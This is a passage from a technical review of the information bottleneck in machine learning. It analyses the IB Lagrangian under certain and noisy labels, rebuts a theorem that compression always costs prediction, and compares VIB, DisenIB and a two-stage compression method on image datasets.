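For ten equally common classes with one label in a thousand wrong, γ is about 0.09 bits. At λ = 0.5, both the rate and the relevance are within 0.17 bits of the corner. With one label in a hundred wrong, the theorem guarantees only that they are within 1.34 bits, which is weak when H(Y) is 3.32 bits. With one in ten wrong, γ exceeds H(Y) and the bound on relevance is uninformative.

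The relevance can be much closer to H(Y) than the theorem guarantees. One example is an input that is a fair bit, with a label that copies it but is flipped with probability 0.001. At λ = 0.5, the theorem's bound on the shortfall from H(Y) is 0.13 bits, but the best encoder falls short by only 0.011 bits. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from label noise, which no representation of the input could predict, and the penalty accounts for about 0.00001 bits.

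This also helps when slight differences in label probabilities push the minimum lossless rate far above H(Y). The optimal rate at a moderate λ still stays near H(Y), because minimizing the Lagrangian discards the tiny amount of relevance that would require a much higher rate to keep.

The other two results hold approximately. At every rate, an encoder that either copies f(X) or outputs a constant is within γ of the best possible relevance. If a classifier always predicts f(X), the relevance of any two of its layers differs by at most −ε log(ε/K), which is about 0.18 bits for ten classes with 1% of labels wrong.

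### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and his co-authors tested the theory on MNIST's 60,000 training images, for which H(Y) is about 2.30 nats. Their encoder had two layers of 800 units followed by a layer of two units. T was the pair of outputs from that last layer, each with Gaussian noise of unit variance added. The noise keeps the rate finite, and T can be plotted directly because it has only two dimensions. A decoder with 800 units turned T into probabilities for the ten digits.

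They trained the network with a method from *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, a paper by Kolchinsky, Tracey and David Wolpert. Like VIB, it minimises cross-entropy plus λ times an upper bound on the rate. It computes the bound from the distances between the encoder's outputs for different images rather than from a prior fixed in advance, so well-separated clusters incur no extra penalty. For each λ, they trained the network 20 times and kept the run with the best score. Across all values of λ, they found only three kinds of solution.

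| λ | Rate (nats) | Relevance (nats) | Appearance of T when plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 8 | About 2.30 | Spread-out clusters |
| Above 0, up to about 0.45 | About 2.30 | About 2.30 | Ten tight clusters, one per digit |
| Above about 0.45 | 0 | 0 | One cluster |

The change between the first two rows is strong evidence that compression does not always make prediction worse. Once λ was positive, the network discarded almost 6 nats (more than 8 bits) of information about the images but kept practically all its information about the labels. These figures are for training data, where the labels are certain by construction.

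The collapse at λ = 0.45 is a different kind of result, because the theory puts it at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the ten tight clusters would score about 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15 nats, while the single cluster scores zero, so the training settled on a much worse solution even though a lossless one was available. The team lists several possible reasons, including the difficulty of non-convex optimisation, errors in the estimated rate, the restricted form of the encoder, and a decoder that does not match the true probabilities. The form of the encoder seems an unlikely cause, since the same network had produced ten tight clusters at lower values of λ. Between 0.45 and 1, the loss of accuracy comes from the training and not from the Lagrangian, although someone who looked only at the accuracy would attribute it to strong compression.

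A newer estimator, from *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (2025), further supports the theory. Its results on MNIST lie almost exactly on the theoretical curve and cluster near the corner, as expected when λ is fixed in advance. VIB approximated the same curve only coarsely.

### Penalising the square of the rate

To reach the points between the constant and the corner, Kolchinsky and his co-authors proposed maximising

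I(T;Y) − w I(X;T)²,

where w is a new weight. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, every bit costs the same amount, λ. Under the squared penalty, the cost of a little more rate is 2w times the rate already used, so each bit costs more than the one before. On the diagonal, each bit adds exactly one bit of relevance. The best rate is where the rising cost reaches 1, at

r = 1/(2w),

or at the corner if that comes first. A different w now selects a different point on the diagonal. Unlike λ, the weight w depends on the unit, so a value for nats does not carry over to bits.

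On MNIST, the squared penalty produced intermediate solutions. As w rose, the network merged digits into fewer clusters. The table compares the number of clusters with the rate from the formula, using ln 10 for H(Y). The last column shows the most information that a given number of tight clusters could carry.

| w (for rates in nats) | Optimal rate (nats) | Clusters found | Maximum for that many clusters (nats) |
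|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.30 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 6 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The trend is right, but training again seems to have compressed too much. At w = 0.2, all ten digits should still have been separate. At w = 0.5, one cluster contained eight of the digits, another contained only the 1s, and the third contained only the 7s. That grouping carries about 0.64 nats and scores 0.43, whereas three clusters of four, three and three digits would have carried 1.09 nats and scored 0.50. Other runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently, which illustrates that the objective depends little on which digits resemble each other.

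*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) showed that squaring is one choice among many. The penalty can be w u(I(X;T)) for any function u that is increasing and strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps rising. The optimum is at the rate r where the slope of the IB curve equals w u′(r). Since u′(r) rises with r and the curve's slope never does, they can be equal at only one rate. If the curve is known, this condition gives the weight w for a desired rate, so one optimisation can replace a search over many weights.

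If u curves too little, the objective behaves much like the ordinary Lagrangian, and the team found that raising the rate to the power 1.5 worked poorly on MNIST. If u curves too sharply, many different weights give nearly the same rate, which makes the curve harder to draw but a target rate easier to hit. With u(r) = exp(η(r − r*)) and a large η, the penalty is negligible below the target rate r* and very large above it. For MNIST with η = 200 and a target of 2 bits, the theoretical rate is 1.974 bits at a weight of 1 and 1.963 bits at a weight of 8. The trained networks also stayed close to 2 bits over a range of weights.

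In the MNIST experiments of Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues, the retained relevance fell in steps as the weight rose, and the steps matched the number of clusters. They could not prove why. If a network is stuck on too low a step, they advise reducing the weight gradually until the network moves up to the next one.

None of these penalties raises the IB curve, so a rate below H(Y) still loses information about the label, whichever u one chooses. For lossless prediction, the ordinary Lagrangian is in theory easier to set, since any λ between 0 and 1 works. The squared penalty reaches the corner only if w is at most 1/(2H(Y)). With rates in bits, that limit is 0.15 for ten equally common classes and 0.05 for a thousand.

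## The argument that compression always costs prediction

When labels are certain, the IB Lagrangian leads to the corner point at any λ between 0 and 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore recommended it as "a robust way" to compress as far as possible without losing prediction. Pan and colleagues cite that paper but present a theorem according to which the Lagrangian can never do this. They also focus on the case where labels are certain, so the two results conflict directly.

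### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns any λ at which the best encoder keeps some information about the input. At such a λ, according to Pan and colleagues, a slight increase in λ strictly lowers both the rate and the retained relevance:

dI(X;T)/dλ < 0 and dI(T;Y)/dλ < 0.

If this is true, no positive λ gives a lossless representation. The optimum at λ would retain less information about Y than the optimum at λ/2, which can retain at most I(X;Y).

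The proof has three steps.

1. *Neither quantity can rise with λ.* Suppose encoder A is best at a low λ and encoder B at a higher one. A scores at least as well as B at the low λ, and B at least as well as A at the high one. Adding the two inequalities shows that A's rate is at least B's. A's relevance must also be at least B's, since otherwise B would have won at the low λ too.
2. *Ignoring the input a little lowers the rate.* Take any encoder that keeps some information. With a small probability ε, let it draw T from the overall distribution p(t) instead of p(t|x). Its rate strictly falls.
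3. *The optimum cannot stay where it is.* At an optimum, Pan and colleagues argue, the derivative of the objective is zero in every direction. A higher λ puts a higher price on the rate, so the change in step 2 now improves the objective. The old encoder is no longer optimal, and the relevance must fall.

The first two steps are sound. The error is in the third.

### Where the proof fails

An optimum must have zero slope only if one can move away from it in both directions. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function f(x) = x has its minimum at 0, where its slope is 1. Encoder probabilities are also limited to the range from 0 to 1, and an encoder that copies the label has every probability at one of those limits.

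Suppose the input is a fair bit and the label always equals it. If an encoder flips the bit with probability ε, its rate and relevance are both 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. Its score is (1 − λ)(1 − h(ε)). Flipping one bit in a thousand lowers the score by 0.0057 bits at λ = 0.5 and by 0.0046 bits at λ = 0.6. Raising λ reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, so the exact copy stays optimal. The slope that Pan and colleagues set to zero is infinite at ε = 0, because h(ε) rises vertically there.

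They state the theorem for a "derivable" Lagrangian, which one could read as excluding such cases. Under that reading the theorem would hold, but it would not cover labels that are certain, the case for which Pan and colleagues define maximum compression.

The theorem does hold for encoders whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. If one such encoder were optimal at two values of λ, the derivative of the objective would be zero at both. Subtracting one condition from the other would show that the derivative of the rate is zero in every direction, which contradicts step 2. So whether compression must worsen prediction depends on whether the best encoder ever uses probabilities of exactly 0.

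### Noisy labels and the unavoidable loss

The argument uses the 1999 paper's condition for an optimal encoder, which is that p(t|x) is proportional to p(t) exp(−KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] / λ). Every optimal encoder must satisfy this condition, although Agmon (2023) points out in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* that some suboptimal ones do too. Suppose that every label is possible for every input, as with an annotator who sometimes confuses cats and dogs. The divergence is then always finite and the exponential is always positive, so each input has some chance of producing every value of T in use. But in a lossless representation, inputs with different label probabilities never share a value of T. So unless all inputs have the same label probabilities, no positive λ has a lossless optimum.

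When each input's label is certain, the divergence is infinite whenever t stands for the wrong label. The exponential is then zero, so the optimal encoder can keep the groups apart.

Comparing the drops in rate and relevance leads to the same conclusion. In the example with 10% of labels flipped, suppose the encoder also flips the species with a small probability ε. The rate falls by h(ε), which is roughly ε log₂(1/ε). The relevance falls by only about 2.5ε bits, because the label was already unreliable.

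| Encoder's flip probability | Rate saved (bits) | Relevance lost (bits) | Lost per bit saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | 0.0025 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000214 | 0.0000025 | 0.12 |

The last column approaches zero as the flips become rarer, so some flipping is worthwhile however small λ is. If the labels were certain, the last column would always be 1, and no flipping would be worthwhile at any λ below 1.

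Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, prove a matching result: if every label is possible for every input, the IB curve has no corners at rates between 0 and H(X). Since the curve is flat above the lossless floor and has no corner there, its slope must fall to zero as it reaches the floor. A positive λ selects a point where the slope is λ, so that point is at a rate below the floor.

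### The size of the loss

For a fair bit whose label is flipped with probability p, the whole IB curve has an exact formula. Asoodeh and Calmon credit it to Wyner and Ziv, whose result has the name Mrs. Gerber's Lemma. In the notation used here,

F(r) = 1 − h(p + (1 − 2p) h⁻¹(1 − r)),

where h⁻¹ gives the probability, at most one half, that has the stated entropy. The best encoder flips the bit at random with some probability q. *A Class of Nonbinary Symmetric Information Bottleneck Problems* (2021) notes that random flipping remains optimal for other kinds of symmetric noise in the label.

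The label disagrees with T with probability s = p + (1 − 2p)q. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

λ log((1 − q)/q) = (1 − 2p) log((1 − s)/s).

Solving this for p = 0.1 gives the optimum at each λ:

| λ | Best flip probability q | Rate (bits) | Retained relevance (bits) | Share of I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 43 million | 1.000 | 0.531 | Over 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.998 | 0.531 | 99.9% |
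| 0.3 | 0.31% | 0.970 | 0.523 | 98.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | 0.882 | 0.492 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 0.696 | 0.407 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 18.9% | 0.300 | 0.187 | 35% |
| 0.64 or more | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Pan and colleagues are right that relevance falls strictly here until it reaches zero, but the fall is tiny at first. For small λ, the best flip probability is about 9^(−0.8/λ). At λ = 0.001, the value that worked best for VIB on MNIST, it would be about 10^(−763), and no experiment could detect the loss. At λ = 0.5, the loss is substantial.

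*The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) adds that this binary source is successively refinable, meaning that one can build the optimal codes on top of each other. For example, one can turn the code for λ = 0.3 into the code for λ = 0.5 by adding more random flips, without going back to the input.

Asoodeh and Calmon also give a general formula for the λ above which the best representation keeps nothing. Replace the input distribution P by any other distribution Q, and compare how far the labels move with how far the inputs moved:

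KL[Q(Y) ‖ P(Y)] / KL[Q(X) ‖ P(X)].

The threshold is the largest value this ratio can approach. For the bit flipped with probability p, it is (1 − 2p)², which gives 0.64 at 10% noise and 0.16 at 30% noise, the case on which Agmon tested a numerical method.

More classes can reduce the loss of relevant information. If there are ten equally common classes and the 10% of wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine, the best encoder at λ = 0.5 keeps 99.1% of the relevant information, compared with 77% for two classes.

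The optimum in the ten-class example also jumps. *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (2023) shows that for three or more classes with this kind of noise, the IB curve begins with a straight stretch. In the example, this stretch has a slope of about 0.82 and ends at a rate of about 0.75 bits. As λ rises past 0.82, the optimum drops from about 0.61 bits of relevance to none, so the derivative in Pan and colleagues' theorem does not exist there. According to a condition that Kolchinsky and colleagues cite, a curve has no straight stretches on its rising part if every label is possible for every input, but the example is an exception.

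One can cap the loss without knowing the curve. An optimal T must score at least as well as the input's group Z, which is lossless at a rate of H(Z). This gives

loss ≤ λ (H(Z) − I(X;T)).

The rate I(X;T) is at least the retained relevance, I(X;Y) minus the loss. Substituting this and rearranging gives

loss ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × H(Z|Y).

When the labels are certain, H(Z|Y) and the loss are both zero. For the noisy bit, H(Z|Y) is 0.469 bits, so the loss at λ = 0.001 is below 0.0005 bits. The cap is loose, but it applies to any problem with a finite floor. The valid part of the theorem therefore proves that a loss exists, but the loss must vanish as λ approaches zero.

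Papers that build on the theorem rarely make this distinction. *Rethinking Selectivity in State Space Models* cites the theorem as a reason to replace the bottleneck with a principle that "allows for no trade-off". But its training objective is a prediction error plus λ times a bound on the information that the model's state keeps about the past. The second term penalizes the rate, as in the IB Lagrangian.

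### How DisenIB works

Pan and colleagues' own remedy, the disentangled information bottleneck (DisenIB), has no penalty on the rate. It adds a second representation, S, also computed from the input, and minimises

−I(T;Y) − I(X;S,Y) + I(S;T).

Minimising the first term makes T predict the label. The second term rewards an S that is enough to reconstruct the input when combined with the label, so S has to hold whatever the label leaves out. The third term penalises any overlap between S and T. For photographs with certain labels, T would hold the species and S the background. If T also held the background, it would overlap with S and the objective would get worse.

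Pan and colleagues call an objective *consistent* if getting close enough to its minimum forces both the rate and the relevance as close as one likes to H(Y). They prove that DisenIB is consistent when labels are certain. The minimum is −H(Y) − H(X), and if the objective is within δ of it, each term is within δ of its own best value. Three facts follow:

- T leaves less than δ of uncertainty about the label.
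- S and the label together leave less than δ of uncertainty about the input.
- S and T share less than δ of information.

The second fact implies that nearly all the information T contains about the input beyond the label must also be in S. The third implies that S and T share almost no information. Pan and colleagues add up the approximation errors and find that the rate exceeds the relevance by at most 3δ, so both are close to H(Y).

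The proof relies on all three terms reaching their best values at once, which Pan and colleagues assume but do not show. This is possible when the set of inputs is finite and each input has only one possible label. Let T be the label. Each input in a class gets its own slice of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as the input's probability within the class, and S is a random point in that slice. S then has the same distribution for every class, but S and the label together identify the input.

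DisenIB's three terms can all be optimized at once, so any positive weights on them give the same optimum, and DisenIB doesn't need a λ to balance them. When labels are certain, the optimum of the IB Lagrangian doesn't depend on λ either, so in theory the Lagrangian can achieve everything DisenIB can in this case.

### DisenIB with noisy labels

The Lagrangian does lose information when labels are noisy, so a remedy would be most useful there. Pan and colleagues write that their method, DisenIB, is "also applicable in general cases", but their proof assumes noiseless labels, and the photographs are a counterexample. The table gives, in bits, the score that DisenIB maximises, I(T;Y) + I(X;S,Y) − I(S;T).

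| Wrong labels | T = species, S = background | T = constant, S = full copy of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.06 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 2 |

The middle column gives the highest score that any lossless T can reach. A noisy label does not determine the species, so S and the label can reconstruct the photograph only if S also contains the species. The penalty on overlap then favours removing the species from T. Once more than about 11% of the labels are wrong, a T that keeps nothing scores higher than every lossless T. The IB Lagrangian does much better, since at 20% noise its optimum at λ = 0.1 still keeps 99.9% of the relevant information.

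### Training with an adversary

Pan and colleagues train DisenIB with neural networks. A classifier's cross-entropy gives a bound on I(T;Y), as in VIB. For I(X;S,Y), a network reconstructs the image from S and the label, and its squared error is the loss.

I(S;T) is harder to estimate because it measures how far the joint distribution of S and T is from the distribution they would have if independent, and Pan and colleagues have no formula for either. They can still draw samples from both. They get joint samples by computing S and T from the same image, and independent samples by shuffling so that S and T come from different images.

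Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart, while the encoders learn to make them indistinguishable. If even the best possible discriminator cannot tell them apart, S and T are independent and I(S;T) is zero. A weak discriminator may fail to tell them apart even when S and T share information.

On MNIST, a classifier given only DisenIB's S was right on 10.1% of test images, which is about chance, while one given only its T was right on 98.2%. Two older methods for separating S from T had almost the same accuracy from T, 98.2% and 98.3%, but their test rates for T were 9.60 and 10.17 nats, compared with 2.71 for DisenIB. DisenIB's T therefore carried about 7 nats less information with no visible loss of accuracy.

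### The comparison at a rate of 2.30 nats

Pan and colleagues also compared DisenIB with VIB, with nonlinear IB (the method Kolchinsky and colleagues used on MNIST), and with versions of both that penalise the squared rate. For each method other than DisenIB, they adjusted the penalty weight until the rate was H(Y), or 2.30 nats. At the corner point, the relevance would be 2.30 nats too.

| Method | Weight on the penalty | Relevance, training data (nats) | Relevance, test data (nats) | Test accuracy |
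|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 97.6% |
| VIB, squared rate | 0.001 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 96.2% |
| Nonlinear IB | 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 97.2% |
| Nonlinear IB, squared rate | 0.001 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 93.3% |
| DisenIB | None | 2.25 | 2.17 | 98.2% |

DisenIB did best on every measure, though the comparison on test data is not quite at equal rates. Pan and colleagues list DisenIB's test relevance as 2.17 nats at a rate of 2.30 nats, but in another table they report a test rate of 2.71 nats. On training data the rate was 2.32 nats, close to the target.

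DisenIB's lead in accuracy varied between datasets. It tied with VIB at 90.1% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and led the best rival by 84.4% to 80.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. The lead was larger on MNIST images slightly altered to fool the classifier. At the smallest alteration tested, DisenIB correctly classified 90.2% of test images and the best rival 75.2%.

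Much of the gap in relevance between VIB and DisenIB may come from a badly calibrated VIB decoder rather than missing information. Pan and colleagues estimated relevance as H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, which underestimates it whenever the decoder's probabilities are wrong. By Fano's inequality, a representation that allows 97.6% accuracy on ten classes can leave at most 0.17 nats of uncertainty about the label. VIB's T should therefore retain at least 2.14 nats, not the estimated 1.99, provided the accuracy and the relevance refer to the same noisy T. The same calculation gives at least 2.17 nats for DisenIB, which matches its reported value.

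Contrary to what Pan and colleagues conclude, the rivals' shortfall does not confirm their theorem, because the theorem is about optimal encoders and these encoders were not optimal. Each training image has one certain label, so the corner point is the exact optimum for all four rivals at the weights in the table. At λ = 0.01, the corner point scores 2.28 nats, while the nonlinear IB run scores 1.93, with a relevance of 1.95 nats at a rate of 2.30.

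Kolchinsky and colleagues had reached the corner on the same training images with nonlinear IB at positive λ up to about 0.45, using a two-unit representation and the best of 20 runs. Pan and colleagues instead adjusted λ to reach a chosen rate, and a network can have the right rate without being at the corner. Taken at face value, a rate of 2.30 nats with a relevance of 1.95 means that T holds 0.35 nats of irrelevant detail and is missing the same amount of information about the label. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most, but the Lagrangian itself cannot be why the network missed the corner, since replacing the irrelevant detail with the missing label information would have raised the Lagrangian's value.

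## Why trained bottlenecks lose accuracy under strong compression

A network can miss the optimum of the IB Lagrangian because it never optimises the Lagrangian itself. Adding the slack in VIB's two bounds to the exact objective gives the loss it trains on:

VIB loss = H(Y|T) + λ I(X;T) + average KL[p(Y|T) ‖ q(Y|T)] + λ KL[p(T) ‖ r(T)].

The first two terms are the exact objective, which equals H(Y) minus the Lagrangian. The other two are the decoder's error and the prior mismatch. Minimising the sum can favour a representation with a worse Lagrangian if its decoder error or prior mismatch is smaller. The encoder can only add Gaussian noise, so it may be unable to produce the best T. Gradient descent may also settle on a worse T than the network could produce.

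### A penalty larger than the rate

*Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, Ono and colleagues, 2024) derives the best encoder for a second-order Taylor approximation of VIB's loss. When K classes are equally common and the input determines the label, this encoder gives each class its own mean in K − 1 dimensions, with all the means equally far apart. It scales the means by √(1 − λ) and adds Gaussian noise of variance λ. For ten classes, VIB's penalty on this encoder is −4.5 ln λ nats. The encoder's output T depends on the input only through the label, so its true rate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

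| λ | VIB's penalty term (nats) | Highest possible true rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 20.7 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 31.1 | 2.30 |

The last row makes it unclear how much information the best MNIST networks of Alemi and his co-authors kept. Their bound on the rate was between roughly 10 and 100 bits, and a representation holding only the label could produce a bound in that range, since 31.1 nats is 45 bits.

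The excess also changes which representation is best. Under the exact objective, the penalty for a T that identifies the label is 2.30λ nats, however far apart its clusters are. Under VIB, the penalty grows without limit as the clusters separate, and Gaussian clusters always overlap a little. VIB's optimum therefore predicts the label imperfectly at every positive λ, even when labels are certain. With the encoder above at λ = 0.5, the best guess from one sample of T would be right about 92% of the time. With the exact optimum, it would always be right.

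*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) describes the prior mismatch as uncontrolled regularisation on top of the bottleneck, which makes it hard to attribute VIB's gains to compression alone. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *GeoIB*, likewise call compression through such bounds "only indirectly controlled". A better prior can remove much of the mismatch. In a worked example from *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a prior with a single scale shared by all components overstates the rate by 6.22 nats. Giving each group of components its own scale reduces the excess to 1.36 nats when the scales are roughly right, and to zero when they are exact.

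### Gaussian noise where random flips are better

Tavakoli and Bose use a noisy version of exclusive-or to isolate the effect of Gaussian noise. The input is two independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, flipped 10% of the time. Neither sign alone gives any information about the label, but the product predicts it as well as the whole input does. Once a network has computed the product, the remaining problem is the fair bit with 10% label noise.

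Tavakoli and Bose compress the product by multiplying it by a gain and adding Gaussian noise, using the best gain for each λ. This does worse than random flipping wherever keeping any information is worthwhile. At λ = 0.5, the Lagrangian is 0.059 bits for the best random flip, about 0.04 bits for the best Gaussian encoder, and zero for a constant.

Gaussian noise does worse than a random flip because the doubt it leaves about the product varies from sample to sample, while a flip always leaves the same doubt. Some samples of T fall near the midpoint and reveal almost nothing. Others make the product nearly certain, which uses more information, but the label's own noise limits how much that certainty improves prediction. The comparison uses exact mutual information, so the prior and the decoder don't contribute to the gap.

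### How a network collapses to a constant

*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer et al., 2019) proves that the constant representation is a stationary point of the exact objective at every λ. The gradient there is zero, so it gives a network no direction for improvement, even when much better representations exist.

A two-class example shows how a network can get there. Suppose it has learned a feature f(X) that equals +1 or −1 equally often and has correlation ρ with the label. The encoder outputs T = a f(X) plus Gaussian noise of unit variance, and the decoder predicts log-odds of 2wT. When the gain a and the decoder weight w are small, the VIB loss in nats is approximately

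ln 2 − ρaw + w²/2 + λa²/2.

Raising a alone only adds to the penalty, and raising w alone only makes the predictions worse, so the two must grow together. With the best w for a given a, the loss changes by (λ − ρ²)a²/2, so the signal grows only if λ is below ρ².

Early in training, features are poor. If ρ is 0.5, then ρ² is 0.25, and at λ = 0.5 the penalty drives the gain towards zero. The feature extractor learns from the label only through a and w, so its training signal fades too. The network may never find a feature with ρ² near 1, whose benefit would have easily outweighed the penalty at the same λ.

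Sometimes a constant is the best answer. Wu and colleagues trained VIB to separate the digits 0 and 1 with 20% of the labels flipped, and it learned nothing unless λ was below about 0.31. The exact threshold is 0.36, by the formula given earlier for a noisy bit. Between 0.31 and 0.36 the failure came from VIB or its training, but above 0.36 no method could have improved on a constant.

The same failure has been known for longer in variational autoencoders (VAEs), where it is called posterior collapse. A VAE is in effect a VIB whose target is the input itself. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, analyse a linear VAE with Gaussian data and prove that its encoder gain shrinks to zero once the penalty weight exceeds 1. In simulations with 50 random starts per setting, two different optimisers also drove the gain to zero. The data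 processing inequality already makes a constant optimal for weights above 1, so the optimisers had found the optimum.

A poorly chosen decoder can make the collapse happen earlier. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that a VAE collapses when the noise variance assumed by its decoder exceeds the data's variance along its most variable direction (the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix). Assuming more noise reduces the penalty for reconstruction errors, so it acts like a larger λ. According to *λ-VAE* (2026), collapse barely affects the decoder when T is already mostly noise. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) gives another cause, a decoder powerful enough to model the data without T. This cannot happen in a VIB classifier, whose decoder gets information about the image only from T.

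### Dividing up the excess cross-entropy

Suppose a network first computes features U = F(X), then compresses U into T, and a decoder q predicts the label from T. Tavakoli and Bose divide the excess of its cross-entropy over the unavoidable H(Y|X) into three parts:

cross-entropy − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y|U) + I(U;Y|T) + average KL[p(Y|T) ‖ q(Y|T)].

The terms are the *representation loss* (label information missing from the features), the *compression loss* (label information in U but missing from T) and the *decoder mismatch*. The proof uses the identity H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), then adds and subtracts I(U;Y) to separate the first two terms. All three terms are nonnegative, so they can't cancel each other.

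In the example of photographs with 10% of labels wrong, let U be the species and T the blurred code. Suppose the decoder gives the species named by T a probability of 90% when the correct figure is 82%. The cross-entropy is then 0.723 bits, which is 0.254 above the unavoidable 0.469. Of this excess, 0.211 bits are compression loss, 0.043 bits are decoder mismatch, and none is representation loss. Retraining the decoder could recover only the decoder mismatch.

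The prior does not appear in this formula. It acts indirectly, by making training choose a T with a larger compression loss.

Kudo and colleagues give a clear example of decoder mismatch. With three classes, the best decoder for their approximate loss never gives the correct class a probability above about 91%. Sharpening its predictions raised the measured relevance considerably without changing the representation.

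### Training the features before compressing them

Tavakoli and Bose's remedy separates learning what is relevant from deciding how much of it to keep.

1. Train an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and no rate penalty.
2. Freeze it, and store its ten output probabilities for every training image. These are the features U.
3. For each λ, train a small compressor that turns U into a noisy T, and a small decoder that turns T into a prediction.

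The compressor starts with features that already predict the label, so the penalty cannot suppress them before they form. The method also fits its Gaussian prior to the mean and variance of T, which removes part of the mismatch.

Armstrong's averaging argument also shows that freezing the features loses nothing at any λ if U is sufficient and the compressor can be any random function of U. But the exclusive-or example shows that sufficient features do not help a compressor that can add only the wrong kind of noise.

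If U is missing ε nats of label information, the earlier bound for coarse groupings also limits the loss in the Lagrangian at every λ. For a finite set of inputs, this loss approaches ε as λ approaches zero, so insufficient features always cause some loss under weak compression. At λ = 1 or more they cause none, because a constant representation is then optimal. The features can also be used on new data. If only the frequencies of the inputs change, and no input becomes more than c times as common, ε grows by a factor of at most c.

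Tavakoli and Bose estimated ε for each of their four datasets by comparing the frozen classifier with a wider network trained from scratch. The estimates ranged from −0.001 to 0.025 nats (a negative value is estimation error), so the features seem to lose little. The bound is much too loose to confirm this. For MNIST, where the estimate is 0.009 nats, the bound allows a loss of 0.39 nats, more than three times the classifier's cross-entropy.

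### The experiment on four image datasets

The comparison used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). Each network trained on at most 5,000 images per dataset. The experiments covered eight values of λ from 0.005 to 0.5 and used ten random seeds. Averaged over datasets and values of λ, the two-stage method classified 65.6% of test images correctly, compared with 57.3% for separately trained VIBs. It needed 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations for training but cut training time only by about half, because fitting many small networks is slow for the number of operations involved.

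The average hides how unevenly the advantage is spread. Each cell below gives the test accuracy of the two-stage method, then that of VIB.

| Dataset | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.26 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% / 95.9% | 93.5% / 93.3% | 86.8% / 86.3% | 75.8% / 67.7% |
| SVHN | 73.6% / 69.6% | 71.1% / 56.9% | 62.9% / 27.2% | 48.8% / 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7% / 58.0% | 55.9% / 50.2% | 46.2% / 26.7% | 29.1% / 10.3% |
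| STL-10 | 56.7% / 54.8% | 53.3% / 47.1% | 44.3% / 29.5% | 31.8% / 13.0% |

At λ = 0.5, VIB's penalty term was zero to two decimal places on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.12 nats on STL-10, so these networks had collapsed or nearly collapsed. On MNIST, VIB still kept up to 1.89 nats. Tavakoli and Bose also trained single models on all four datasets mixed together, and in this setting VIB collapsed on every dataset at λ = 0.5, including MNIST.

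It is tempting to blame all of this on poor optimisation, but the loss itself points elsewhere. Adding the cross-entropy to λ times the penalty term gives the test loss of each method at λ = 0.5:

| Dataset | Two-stage (nats) | VIB (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| SVHN | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| STL-10 | 2.28 | 2.28 |

On CIFAR-10, a network that guesses at random and one that is right 29% of the time score almost the same on the training objective, so VIB's collapse there was only a minor failure by that measure.

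Compression can be lossless at every λ below 1 when the labels are certain, but a network trained on 5,000 images cannot predict the labels of new images with certainty. Wu and colleagues note that a model's limited capacity has the same effect as extra noise in the labels. As a rough guide, if the only thing to compress is the predicted class from a ten-class classifier that is right 59% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, a constant representation becomes optimal at a λ of about 0.35. Real classifiers are more confident on some images than others, which raises this threshold, but on CIFAR-10 a λ of 0.5 is evidently close to it.

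Elsewhere, training did fail. On SVHN at λ = 0.26, VIB's loss was 2.15 nats when 1.97 was achievable. In the mixed setting at λ = 0.5, its loss on MNIST was 2.30, compared with 1.76 for the two-stage method. Results also varied with the seed. In the mixed setting at λ = 0.26, the confidence interval for VIB's average accuracy was ±7 points, so some runs had collapsed much further than others.

Under weak compression, VIB does better than the two-stage method on most measures other than accuracy. Its cross-entropy, averaged over the datasets, was lower at every λ up to 0.07, and was 0.12 nats lower at λ = 0.005. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual share of correct predictions. (The paper's abstract states the opposite for λ ≤ 0.036, but its tables and conclusion both show that the two-stage method is worse there.) Averaged over all eight values of λ,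 VIB's loss was 1.41 nats and the two-stage method's was 1.49.

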